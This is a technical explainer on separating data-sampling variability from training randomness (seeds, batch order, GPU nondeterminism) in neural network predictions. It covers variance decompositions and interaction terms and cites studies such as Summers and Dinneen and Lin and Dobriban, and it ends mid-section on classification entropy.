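# Training randomness and data sampling as separate sources of variation in neural network predictions

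## What are the two sources of variation in a network's prediction?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network's prediction for a new case depends partly on which examples its builders collected. It also depends on chance during training, because the algorithm starts from random weights and works through the examples in random order, a small batch at a time. Data variability is how much a prediction would change if the network were trained on a different set of examples from the same population. Procedural variability is how much it would change if the network were trained again on the same examples with different random choices.

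Ordinary confidence intervals come from classical statistics' well-developed theory of data variability, which mostly takes the fitting procedure as fixed. This assumption is harmless for an ordinary regression, since the same data always give the same fitted line, but a neural network trained twice on the same data will usually give different predictions.

### One patient, two ways of retraining

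Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured both effects on simulated patients whose true risk they knew. They trained each type of model 100 times, each time on a fresh sample of 500 patients. They then trained it 100 times on a single fixed sample, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the batches. The table gives the width of the middle 95% of the resulting predictions for patients with a true risk between 0.3 and 0.4, including one with a true risk of 0.381.

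| Model | New data, 500 patients | New data, 5,000 patients | New training randomness only, 500 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic solver | 0.250 | 0.078 | 0.000 |
| Network, one hidden layer | 0.375 | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Network, two hidden layers | 0.469 | 0.145 | 0.124 |

With 500 patients, the two-layer network's risk estimate for the same person could vary by 47 percentage points depending on the sample, and by 12 points from training randomness alone. The data effect is nearly four times as large, although Miller and Blume call the two comparable in size. A 12-point difference is still enough to change a treatment decision when the estimate is near a threshold.

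Summary scores do not show these changes in individual predictions. Over the 100 runs on fixed data, the two-layer network's accuracy stayed at 73.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates an extreme case for language models: two fine-tuning runs (further training of an existing model) both reach 60% accuracy, but their predictions overlap on only 20% of the items. This is the smallest possible overlap, because two models that are each right on 60% of the items must both be right on at least 20%.

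### Notation and basic terms

Write the trained network's prediction as

$$\hat h(x; D, \gamma),$$

where $x$ is the input (one patient's measurements), $D$ is the training set and $\gamma$ stands for everything random in the training. Once $D$ and $\gamma$ are both fixed, nothing random remains. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, use the same device and treat the prediction as a deterministic function of dataset and seed. Retraining with new randomness gives $\hat h(x; D, \gamma')$, and retraining on new data gives $\hat h(x; D', \gamma)$.

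A seed is the number from which the software generates its random choices. Two runs with seed 42 start from the same weights and take the batches in the same order, and changing the seed to 43 changes both. The seed does not completely determine $\gamma$, because parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from run to run, which changes the rounding errors.

An estimator is any rule that turns data into a guess at an unknown quantity. For example, the average height of 49 people is an estimator of the average height in their town. A training algorithm evaluated at $x$ is also an estimator, but it takes $\gamma$ as an input in addition to the data. The variance of an estimator is the average squared distance of its values from their mean. If three retrainings give risks of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, the mean is 0.40 and the variance is about 0.007.

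A confidence interval is a range, computed from the data by a stated rule, that should contain a fixed target in a stated share of repetitions. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the textbook case of normally distributed measurements with a known standard deviation $\sigma$, where the 95% interval is the sample mean plus or minus $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. With a standard deviation of 7 cm and 49 people, that is the mean plus or minus 1.96 cm. If a thousand research groups each measured 49 people from the town, about 950 of their intervals would contain the town's true average. The share of intervals that contain the target is called the coverage. If only 700 of the thousand intervals contained the true average, the coverage would be 70% instead of the stated 95%, however narrow the intervals were.

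The widths in the table above describe how much predictions vary when a network is retrained. They are not confidence intervals, and Miller and Blume give no guarantee for them.

Researchers can rarely collect a hundred fresh datasets outside a simulation, so they use the bootstrap to imitate doing so. Given 500 patient records, for example, they draw 500 with replacement, so that some records appear more than once and roughly 37% do not appear at all. They refit the model to this sample and repeat the process. The spread of the refitted models' predictions estimates the spread that new data would produce. A deep ensemble instead averages the predictions of several networks trained on the same records with different seeds. If five networks predict 0.31, 0.44, 0.38, 0.35 and 0.42, the ensemble prediction is 0.38.

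### Three kinds of error, and noise

Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, supplied the division on which much of the later work relies. Their subject is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the true relationship between inputs and outcomes. An earlier draft by the same three researchers, *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021), had already tried to estimate data variability after removing the procedural part. The 2023 version places four predictors in a row and names the gaps between neighbours:

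- $h_B(x)$, the best possible prediction at $x$, which only someone who knew the true relationship could make. For a patient's risk under squared error, it is the true risk.
- $h^*(x)$, the prediction that the chosen kind of network would approach with unlimited data, once averaging had removed the training randomness.
- $\bar h(x; D)$, the average prediction over all possible training randomness for the one dataset at hand.
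- $\hat h(x; D, \gamma)$, the prediction of the single network that somebody actually trained.

The total error of the trained network is then a sum of three gaps:

$$\hat h(x;D,\gamma)-h_B(x)=\underbrace{\hat h(x;D,\gamma)-\bar h(x;D)}_{\text{procedural variability}}+\underbrace{\bar h(x;D)-h^*(x)}_{\text{data variability}}+\underbrace{h^*(x)-h_B(x)}_{\text{model approximation error}}$$

Suppose a patient's true risk is 0.38. Networks of this type would converge to a prediction of 0.37 with unlimited data, the average prediction over seeds on the actual dataset is 0.45, and the one trained network predicts 0.50. The procedural gap is +0.05, the data gap is +0.08 and the approximation error is −0.01, which add up to the total error of 0.12. Another seed would change only the procedural gap. Another dataset would change the data gap and also the procedural gap, because the effect of a given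 seed can differ between datasets. Neither would change the approximation error, which Huang and colleagues treat as negligible for very large networks because they can approximate almost any function.

Neither source includes noise in the outcomes. The patient with a true risk of 0.38 will either die or survive, and even a perfect model cannot predict which from the recorded measurements. *Sources of Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines this noise, usually called aleatoric uncertainty, as the variance of the outcome given the inputs, and counts all other uncertainty as epistemic. For this patient the variance is $0.38 \times 0.62$, or about 0.24, regardless of the network. The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the inputs are. The paper gives the example of a die roll, which is pure chance to someone who records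 nothing about the throw but would be predictable to someone who measured every relevant physical quantity. Likewise, another blood test could let a model learn to predict some of what is now noise in the patient's outcome.

A range for a future observation differs from a confidence interval for a prediction because it has to allow for outcome noise. A confidence interval in the sense of Huang and colleagues is meant to cover $h^*(x)$, a fixed number, so it has to allow only for data and procedural variability.

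Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position*, extend the scheme to include distribution shift, where the cases a model meets in use differ from those in its training data, and estimation bias, a systematic pull on the predictions. Such bias can come, for instance, from regularisation, the penalty that keeps a network from fitting its examples too closely. In one of their simulations, the members of a deep ensemble all missed a rapidly changing part of the true curve in much the same way, so the epistemic estimate stayed low where the error was large. Agreement among retrained networks therefore doesn't prove that they are right. In the three-gap sum, a bias that fades as the dataset grows is part of the data gap, which can have a nonzero average as well as a spread.

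### The seed-averaged predictor

The boundary between data and procedural variability runs through the third item in the row, the seed-averaged predictor:

$$\bar h(x; D) = \mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[\hat h(x; D, \gamma)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\gamma$ means an average over the training randomness with the dataset held fixed. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (Williams and Schuler, 2026) defines the same average for any learning algorithm that uses a seed. Computing it exactly by brute force is infeasible because it would take a training run for every possible seed, but a deep ensemble approaches it as the number of members grows. Huang and colleagues describe it as an idealised ensemble of infinitely many networks.

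The seed-averaged predictor $\bar h(x; D)$ separates the two sources because it depends on the dataset $D$ but not on the training randomness $\gamma$. Any change in $\bar h(x; D)$ between datasets therefore comes from the data, and any difference between a single network and $\bar h(x; D)$ on the same dataset comes from training randomness. An ensemble of $m$ networks has $1/m$ of a single network's procedural variance and the same data variability as the seed-averaged predictor.

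Haußmann and colleagues divide the two sources at the function that fits the training data best, while Huang and colleagues divide them at the average over seeds. The two points coincide for a linear regression. A large network can have many nearly perfect fits that disagree away from the training examples, so "the best fit" may not single out one prediction, whereas the average over seeds does. Haußmann and colleagues also warn that the split is conceptual and that the two sources can't be strictly separated in practice, because changing the size or make-up of the dataset can make training more or less stable.

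### Why the distinction matters

Reducing the two sources of variation takes different methods. In the table above, ten times as much data cut the two-layer network's spread across datasets from 0.469 to 0.145, a factor of 3.2. This is close to the factor of 3.16, the square root of ten, that classical theory predicts, because the standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. An ensemble of five networks would have barely reduced that spread. It would have cut the spread due to training randomness from 0.124 to roughly 0.055, if the predictions follow a bell curve, and would have required five training runs but no new patients.

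More data may also reduce procedural variability, but that isn't guaranteed. Williams and Schuler expect the variance across seeds to shrink as the dataset grows for any sensible algorithm, though at a generally unknown rate. Huang and colleagues hold that procedural variability remains even with infinite data. More training runs cannot make up for an unrepresentative sample. If a thousand networks are trained on the same 500 unrepresentative patients, their average prediction will be stable but still skewed by that sample.

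An interval around a single network's prediction is too narrow if it leaves out either source. Suppose the two sources contribute independent normal errors with equal variance, and an analyst builds a 95% interval from only one of them. The true standard deviation is then $\sqrt 2$ times the assumed one, and coverage falls to about 83%. If the omitted source has three times the variance of the included one, coverage falls to about 67%.

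In practice, analysts sometimes leave out one source of variation or the other. They often read the disagreement within a deep ensemble as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, although every member is trained on the same data and the disagreement therefore omits variation from data sampling. Jiménez and colleagues compared a ten-member ensemble with a reference grid of 20 datasets and 10 random initialisations for each, and found that the ensemble underestimated the grid's total variance.

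The opposite omission is common in model evaluation, where authors resample the test items but keep the same trained model. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) reports such intervals and warns that a model retrained with another seed could score outside them. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) shows how far off these intervals can be. In one comparison of two methods on gaze data, the interval based on differences between seeds was about six times as wide as the one from resampling test images. In another comparison, with three seeds, the image-based interval excluded zero, which suggested a real difference between the methods, but the seed-level test was far from significant. With two more seeds, neither analysis showed a clear difference.

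Training randomness also lets an analyst cheat. Williams and Schuler imagine a trial statistician whose prespecified analysis uses machine learning to adjust for patients' characteristics. The analysis finds no effect of the drug. The statistician then changes the seed, reruns the analysis on the same data, gets a significant effect and submits that result.

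## How does randomness in training change what a network predicts?

The symbol $\gamma$ stands for several random inputs to training. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) follows earlier work in sorting them into algorithmic sources, which designers build into training on purpose, and implementation sources, which come from the hardware and software.

### The sources of randomness

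Training starts from random weights because, if all the neurons in a layer began with the same weights, they would receive the same updates and remain identical. Software usually draws each weight from a bell curve centered on zero.

Batch order is another source of randomness. Most programs reshuffle the examples before every epoch, which is one full pass through the training set. Each batch gives a slightly different estimate of how the weights should change, so the course of training depends on which examples are in each batch and the order of the batches.

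Data augmentation randomly alters the training examples, for instance by flipping or cropping photographs. Dropout switches off a random subset of neurons at each step so that the network doesn't depend on a few of them.

The last source is the order of additions on parallel hardware, which affects rounding. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into parts and may combine the parts in whatever order they finish. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one such operation. No seed controls the order, so removing this variation requires deterministic versions of the operations, which slowed training by about 15% in that study. Asynchronous updates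 in large jobs that run on many machines can also change the order of additions, according to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019).

A "seed" controls different sources of randomness in different programs. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed determined the initial weights and the dropout but not the shuffling of the data, so all three runs in each comparison processed the batches in the same order. The reported standard deviations therefore don't include variation from batch order.

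### How a tiny difference grows

At each step, the algorithm moves the weights $w$ a short way downhill on the loss $L$, a number that measures how badly the network fits the current batch $B_t$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L_{B_t}(w_t).$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient, the direction of steepest increase, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Now take two runs with the same batches whose weights differ by a small amount $\delta_t$. After one more step the difference is approximately

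$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ describes the curvature of the loss. Along a direction with curvature $h$, the step multiplies the difference by $1-\eta h$. In a valley $h$ is positive, and the difference shrinks as long as the steps aren't too long. On a ridge $h$ is negative, the factor is greater than one and the difference grows.

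A strictly convex loss has a single valley, so runs from different starting points end in the same place. A neural network's loss is non-convex, with many valleys separated by ridges. A simple example is the one-weight loss $(w^2-1)^2/4$, which has valleys at −1 and 1 and a ridge at 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight that starts at 0.001 grows by about 10% per step at first and is close to 1 after 100 steps. A weight that starts at −0.001 ends up near −1. A real network has thousands or millions of weights and may take tens of thousands of steps, so it has many more chances to land on either side of a ridge.

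Summers and Dinneen changed one starting weight by a single bit, the smallest change that the computer can store (for example, from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313). In linear models, which have a convex loss, this altered no test predictions. In networks with one hidden layer, it made accuracy vary with a standard deviation of 0.28 percentage points. They also trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one pair of runs whose starting weights differed by a single bit, the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, both networks were about 90% accurate. Over 100 runs with random one-bit changes, however, pairs of trained networks still disagreed on 10.6% of the test images.

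Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a partly trained network, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both copies with identical batches and augmentation. Slightly changing a single weight at the very start of training was enough to send the copies into different valleys. They identified separate valleys by the loss barrier, which is the rise in loss along the straight line between two sets of weights. Reordering a network's hidden neurons doesn't change its predictions, so networks in different valleys may compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. But the barriers didn't fall when Kwok and colleagues reordered the neurons to match as closely as possible. The hidden layers' responses to the same images also differed, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions. The gap between the copies did not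 grow exponentially throughout training, so the formula for $\delta_t$ explains how the runs separate but does not predict how far apart they finish.

The same nudge had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and still found almost the full spread in accuracy, which seems to contradict this result. But they let a random source vary at every step from then on, whereas Kwok and colleagues made one nudge. The studies also used different measures, and two networks in the same valley can still disagree on individual examples.

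Stability also depends on the network and the training recipe. Kwok and colleagues found that using wider, shallower networks and increasing the learning rate more slowly at the start of training reduced the divergence but did not eliminate it. Pretrained networks were usually far more stable than randomly initialised ones. However, on two tasks, a fully pretrained version of the language model BERT was less stable during fine-tuning than its earlier checkpoints.

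### Varying one source at a time

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained thousands of CIFAR-10 classifiers with separate seeds for the initial weights, the batch order and the augmentation. If these three sources contributed equal and separate shares of the variance, varying one alone would produce $1/\sqrt3$, or about 58%, of the standard deviation produced by varying all three.

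After 64 epochs, varying all three gave a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.160%. Varying only the initial weights gave 0.158%, which is statistically indistinguishable at 4,000 runs, and either of the other sources alone also gave about the full spread. Short training came closer to the intuition that each source adds something. At four epochs, varying only the initial weights gave 0.38%, against 0.45% for all three. (Jordan also found that most of the spread after long training reflects the finite test set, with little difference in the networks' underlying accuracy.)

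Jordan then multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001. In short runs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5% of test predictions, while networks with entirely different seeds disagreed on about 8.5%. After 128 epochs, these rates were 5.14% and 5.19%, respectively. Changing only the first batch, or the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect.

Summers and Dinneen had earlier found the same pattern with 100 runs per source:

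| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test images on which two networks disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Batch order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| GPU operations | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The procedural variability in these experiments is saturated, meaning that any one disturbance produces nearly all of it. This was not the case on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, where a one-bit change made networks disagree on 0.30% of the images, compared with 0.56% when everything varied.

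### Why the variances do not add up

Suppose a prediction is 0.6 if two tossed coins match and 0.4 if they don't. Fixing either coin and tossing the other still gives 0.6 half the time and 0.4 half the time. Each coin alone therefore produces the full variance, so fixing one would not reduce the spread, and adding the two variances would give twice the true total.

In general, the variance from two independent sources $A$ and $B$ has three parts:

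$$V_{\text{total}} = V_A + V_B + V_{AB}.$$

$V_A$ is the variance from $A$ after averaging over $B$, $V_B$ is the variance from $B$ after averaging over $A$, and $V_{AB}$ is the joint part, which depends on the combination of the two. An experiment that fixes $B$ and varies $A$ measures $V_A + V_{AB}$ on average, and one that fixes $A$ and varies $B$ measures $V_B + V_{AB}$ on average, so adding the two results counts the joint part twice. In the coin example all of the variance is joint, and in Jordan's long runs nearly all of it is.

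Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, found a less extreme case in image generators. Their training method adds another source of randomness by mixing fresh noise into the images at every step. They trained 24 or 25 networks per condition and scored each on ten sets of 50,000 images using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better).

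| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of FID | Share of the full variance |
|---|---|---|
| Training noise | 0.336 | 59% |
| Initial weights | 0.294 | 45% |
| Batch order | 0.221 | 25% |
| All three | 0.438 | 100% |

The three shares add up to 129%, so treating the sources as independent would give a standard deviation of 0.50, which is 14% too high. The effects overlap because all three sources act through the same weights, and the effect of one depends on the others.

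Dufour and colleagues showed that how well a set of initial weights performs depends on the batch order and training noise used with it. They combined 10 sets of initial weights with 15 pairings of batch order and training noise. The set with the best average score came first in only 5 of the 15 pairings, and most sets ranked in both the top three and the bottom three at least once. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found the same in small language models trained on statements about the positions of cities. They combined the initial weights from each of ten runs with the batch order from every run. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights would do with other batch orders, or how well its batch order would do with other initial weights.

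Variances from experiments that each vary one source therefore can't simply be added. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) give the same warning about their own measurements in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. For the same reason, removing one source may reduce the variation very little. Coakley and Gundersen cite a study by Zhuang and colleagues which concluded that controlling randomness is only worthwhile if engineers do it at every level of the system. The training data and the seed can also have a joint effect of this kind.

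### Does the same seed reproduce a run?

A fixed seed may not reproduce a run on a GPU. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) measured churn, the share of individual predictions that change class between two training runs. With identical initial weights, batches and augmentation, churn was zero on CPUs but 3.7% on GPUs, where the weights began to diverge within 100 steps. With nothing held fixed, churn on CPUs was about 8%, so rounding differences on GPUs alone produced almost half as much.

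Dufour and colleagues got a different result when they retrained their image generator 24 times with every seed fixed. The final weights typically differed by 5 to 6% of their overall size, and in one run by 33%, but the standard deviation of FID was only 0.047. Scoring noise could account for much of that, since averaging ten scores that each have a standard deviation of 0.119 would leave a standard deviation of about 0.038. They conclude that hardware effects are not a meaningful source of variation in FID. Individual images may still have changed, because FID describes a whole set of images, but the result shows that the saturation in the CIFAR-10 experiments doesn't carry over to every model and measure.

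Training can be made exactly repeatable. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports identical weights across independent runs after replacing random initial weights with fixed patterns, using a fixed batch schedule and removing nondeterministic GPU operations. But the choice of starting pattern and schedule is still arbitrary, and a different choice could have led to different predictions.

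### Initial weights or batch order?

Earlier studies disagreed about whether initial weights or batch order matters more. According to Jordan's review, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that batch order had the smaller effect when the learning rate was below its best value. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found that the initial weights mattered more. On CPUs, giving two networks the same batches and augmentation reduced churn only from 7.96% to 7.87%, while giving them the same initial weights reduced it to 5.74%.

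Other results suggest that batch order matters more than initial weights. Jordan reads Bouthillier and colleagues as finding a larger effect for batch order, although their own summary describes the two effects as about equal. *FAIR-Ensemble* (2023) reports that changing the initial weights or augmentation made very little difference when the batch order stayed the same.

Saturation could explain part of this disagreement. After long training, either source alone produces nearly as much spread as both together, so a ranking of the two mostly reflects sampling error. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), for example, the standard deviation of a language model's loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. Each figure comes from five runs and is uncertain by about a third, so the difference between the first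 two could easily be due to chance. With short training or a low learning rate, the spread has not saturated and the sources can have different effects. A low learning rate may make the effect of the initial weights larger, because they differ fully between runs from the first step and the network moves away from them slowly.

Saturation can't account for all the findings. In *FAIR-Ensemble*, new initial weights alone produced noticeably less than the full disagreement between networks, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues reduced churn by sharing the initial weights. Neither result should occur if training is saturated. They suggest that the balance between the two sources depends on the training recipe.

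## How is the variance divided between data and training?

The dataset and the seed can have a joint effect on a prediction, just as the initial weights and the batch order can. Any division of the variance into a data part and a training part has to include this joint effect in one of the two parts, and the usual formula includes it in the training part.

### The law of total variance

For one fixed input $x$, write $f(D,\gamma)$ for the prediction $\hat h(x;D,\gamma)$ and $\bar f(D)$ for the seed-averaged prediction $\bar h(x;D)$. Let $\mu$ be the average over all datasets and seeds. The distance of a single prediction from $\mu$ is then

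$$f(D,\gamma)-\mu = \big[f(D,\gamma)-\bar f(D)\big] + \big[\bar f(D)-\mu\big].$$

Squaring this gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. The product averages to zero, because for any given dataset $\bar f(D)-\mu$ is a fixed number and $f(D,\gamma)-\bar f(D)$ averages to zero over the seeds. The result is the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[f\mid D]\big)}_{\text{data}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(f\mid D)\big]}_{\text{training}}.$$

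The data term is the variance over datasets of the seed-averaged prediction. The training term is the variance across seeds on a fixed dataset, averaged over datasets. The variance across seeds on a particular dataset can be far from this average. If it is 0.002 on half of all datasets and 0.018 on the other half, the training term is 0.010, although no dataset has that variance.

In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018), Neal, Mittal and colleagues introduced this split for neural networks while investigating why wider networks' predictions varied less. They named the two terms "variance due to sampling" and "variance due to optimization", and described the split as one of several ways to separate the sources. Jiménez and colleagues use the same formula for data and procedural uncertainty.

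### Two datasets and two seeds

Suppose there are only two possible datasets and two possible seeds, all equally likely, and training gives these predictions:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Dataset B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average over datasets | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Two of the four predictions are 0.2 away from the overall mean of 0.6 and the other two are equal to it, so the total variance is $(0.04+0+0.04+0)/4 = 0.02$. The seed-averaged predictions are 0.7 and 0.5, which have a variance of 0.01. Within each dataset, the two predictions are 0.1 above and below their average, which also gives a variance of 0.01. By this calculation, data and training account for half of the total variance each.

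The law of total variance is equally valid with the two variables exchanged:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f)=\mathrm{Var}_\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_D[f\mid\gamma]\big)+\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[\mathrm{Var}_D(f\mid\gamma)\big].$$

If we instead average over datasets first, the mean is 0.6 for both seeds, so the training term is zero. Under seed 1, the datasets give 0.8 and 0.4, which have a variance of 0.04. Under seed 2, they both give 0.6, so the variance is zero. The data term is the mean of these two variances, 0.02, and now accounts for 100% of the total.

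Both calculations are correct. They differ because the seed has a large effect within each dataset but no main effect, meaning that neither seed gives higher predictions on average over both datasets. Changing from seed 1 to seed 2 lowers the prediction by 0.2 on dataset A and raises it by 0.2 on dataset B.

### The symmetric form and the interaction

Two pairs of researchers independently proposed a division that does not depend on the order of averaging: Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, and Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?* Both used the analysis of variance (ANOVA), a classical statistical method that gives the same three-part sum as for two sources of training randomness:

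$$\mathrm{Var}(f)=V_D+V_\gamma+V_{D\gamma},$$

$$V_D=\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[f\mid D]\big),\qquad V_\gamma=\mathrm{Var}_\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_D[f\mid\gamma]\big).$$

$V_D$ and $V_\gamma$ are the main effects of the data and the seed, and the joint part $V_{D\gamma}$ is their interaction. In the example, the main effects alone would give 0.7 for both seeds on dataset A and 0.5 for both on dataset B. The actual predictions differ from these by +0.1 and −0.1 on A and by −0.1 and +0.1 on B, so $V_{D\gamma}=0.01$. The main effects are $V_D=0.01$ and $V_\gamma=0$.

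The two versions of the law of total variance assign the interaction differently:

| Order of averaging | Data term | Training term |
|---|---|---|
| Over seeds first (the usual formula) | $V_D$ | $V_\gamma+V_{D\gamma}$ |
| Over datasets first | $V_D+V_{D\gamma}$ | $V_\gamma$ |

The usual formula therefore counts the interaction as procedural. This is reasonable for someone who has one dataset and wants to know how much variance an ensemble could remove. As Lin and Dobriban point out, $V_D$ is the variance of an ensemble averaged over all initialisations, so ensembling can eliminate both $V_\gamma$ and $V_{D\gamma}$. The other order suits someone who always trains with seed 1 and wants to know how much the prediction would vary with new data. Averaged over the possible fixed seeds, this variance is 0.02 in the example, twice the data term in the usual formula.

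Adlam and Pennington also considered averaging over both sources, with one network for every combination of $k_D$ independent datasets and $k_\gamma$ seeds. The variance of the average is

$$\frac{V_D}{k_D}+\frac{V_\gamma}{k_\gamma}+\frac{V_{D\gamma}}{k_D\,k_\gamma}.$$

For a fixed number of networks, the best ratio of datasets to seeds is $V_D/V_\gamma$. The interaction doesn't affect this choice because it is divided by the total number of networks. For example, if $V_D$ is 0.04 and $V_\gamma$ is 0.01, the best split of sixteen networks is eight datasets with two seeds each. The main effects then contribute 0.0100 to the variance, compared with 0.0125 for four datasets with four seeds each.

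The same method works for more than two sources. With three sources, the variance splits into seven terms: three main effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. Adlam and Pennington proved that this is the only decomposition that treats all sources alike and in which the terms for any group of sources add up to the variance that group explains.

The symmetric form requires the seed to be independent of the data. Jain and Bates note that it normally is, since people choose seeds without regard to the dataset. Williams and Schuler imagine a statistician who changes the seed after seeing an unwelcome result, which makes the seed depend on the data. In the extreme case, every dataset has its own unique seed, and either variable alone explains all of the variance. $V_D$ and $V_\gamma$ then both equal the total, so the interaction would have to be negative, which is impossible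 for a variance.

### How large the interaction can be

Both pairs of researchers calculated the interaction for simplified two-layer networks, in which the first layer keeps its random initial weights and only the second layer learns. These models have exact solutions in the limit where the numbers of inputs, training examples and hidden neurons grow in proportion. They also show double descent, in which the test error peaks when the network is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, then falls again as the network grows further.

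Adlam and Pennington found that the interaction, $V_{D\gamma}$, causes this peak. Without regularisation, $V_{D\gamma}$ grows without limit at the peak, while $V_D$, $V_\gamma$ and the bias remain finite. An analyst would attribute the peak to training after averaging over seeds first, but to the data after averaging over datasets first. Averaging over many seeds or many datasets shrinks the interaction and so lowers the peak. The peak occurs even without noise in the training labels, but noise makes it higher.

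Lin and Dobriban studied a linear version with a small regularisation penalty, which keeps the peak finite. The table shows the values their formulas give at the peak, with equal numbers of hidden neurons and training examples, for one of the settings they plotted. The data terms include both the choice of examples and the noise in their labels.

| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
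| Data, $V_D$ | 0.316 | 21% |
| Initial weights, $V_\gamma$ | 0.131 | 9% |
| Interaction, $V_{D\gamma}$ | 1.027 | 70% |
| Total | 1.474 | 100% |

The order of averaging can determine which source of variance looks larger. The data's share is 21% if the average over seeds is taken first and 91% if the average over datasets is taken first. Lin and Dobriban used this kind of reversal to question a conclusion by d'Ascoli and colleagues, who had divided the variance in one order and argued that label noise and initialisation dominated. With a different order, the sampling of the training examples was the largest source. The 21% and 91% figures describe the peak of a model whose first layer is never trained, so they don't indicate how large the interaction is in an ordinary trained network.

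### Does "the same seed" mean anything on two datasets?

The interaction compares a seed's effect on one dataset with its effect on another, which assumes that the seed stands for the same thing on both. This is true for initial weights, because seed 1 gives a network the same starting weights whether it learns from dataset A or dataset B. The interaction therefore has a clear meaning in the two simplified models above, where the initial weights are the only training randomness.

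Using the same seed on two datasets does not give the runs a meaningful batch order in common if the records are in random order. Seed 1 might put records 17, 203 and 5 in the first batch of both runs, but record 17 is one patient in dataset A and another in dataset B. The runs share only the positions of the records in the file.

If a program shuffles the records once and uses the same order in every epoch, the main effect of batch order is exactly zero, provided the records are independent draws from one population. Rearranging a random dataset in any fixed way leaves its distribution unchanged, so the average prediction over all datasets is the same for every batch order. All of the influence of batch order therefore counts as interaction, however much it changes individual predictions. If the program reshuffles before each epoch, a main effect is possible, because some seeds may leave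 longer gaps than others between appearances of the same example.

The order of records in a file can also change how the variance is divided. If the seeds in the two-by-two example control only the batch order, re-sorting the records of dataset B might swap its two predictions, giving 0.6 under seed 1 and 0.4 under seed 2. The averages for the two seeds would become 0.7 and 0.5, so $V_\gamma$ would rise from 0 to 0.01 and the interaction would fall from 0.01 to 0. With datasets averaged first, the data's share would drop from 100% to 50%, although the patients and the training method were unchanged. With seeds averaged first, it would stay at 50%, because the average prediction for dataset B would still be 0.5.

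*Performing global sensitivity analysis on simulations of a continuous-time Markov chain model* (2022) proves the general result for random simulations of the kind used in epidemiology. Their uncertain parameters correspond to the dataset here, and their internal randomness to the training randomness. Under this correspondence, $V_D$ and $V_\gamma+V_{D\gamma}$ do not depend on how the seed is translated into random choices, but $V_\gamma$ alone and $V_D+V_{D\gamma}$ generally do.

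*Sensitivity Analysis in the Presence of Intrinsic Stochasticity* (2023), which deals with simulations of fractured rock, warns that changes in an imagined seed "may not even have contextual meaning". The seed in that analysis is a mathematical device that nobody can observe or control, but an engineer can set a network's seed and reuse its initial weights. The warning therefore applies more directly to batch order than to initial weights.

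The usual formula avoids this problem because it uses only the spread of predictions on each dataset, without matching seeds across datasets. Estimating the interaction separately does require matching seeds, so the estimate is hard to interpret without knowing which random choices the seed controlled.

### Classification and entropy

A classifier predicts a probability for each class, and researchers often measure the uncertainty of such a prediction by its entropy:

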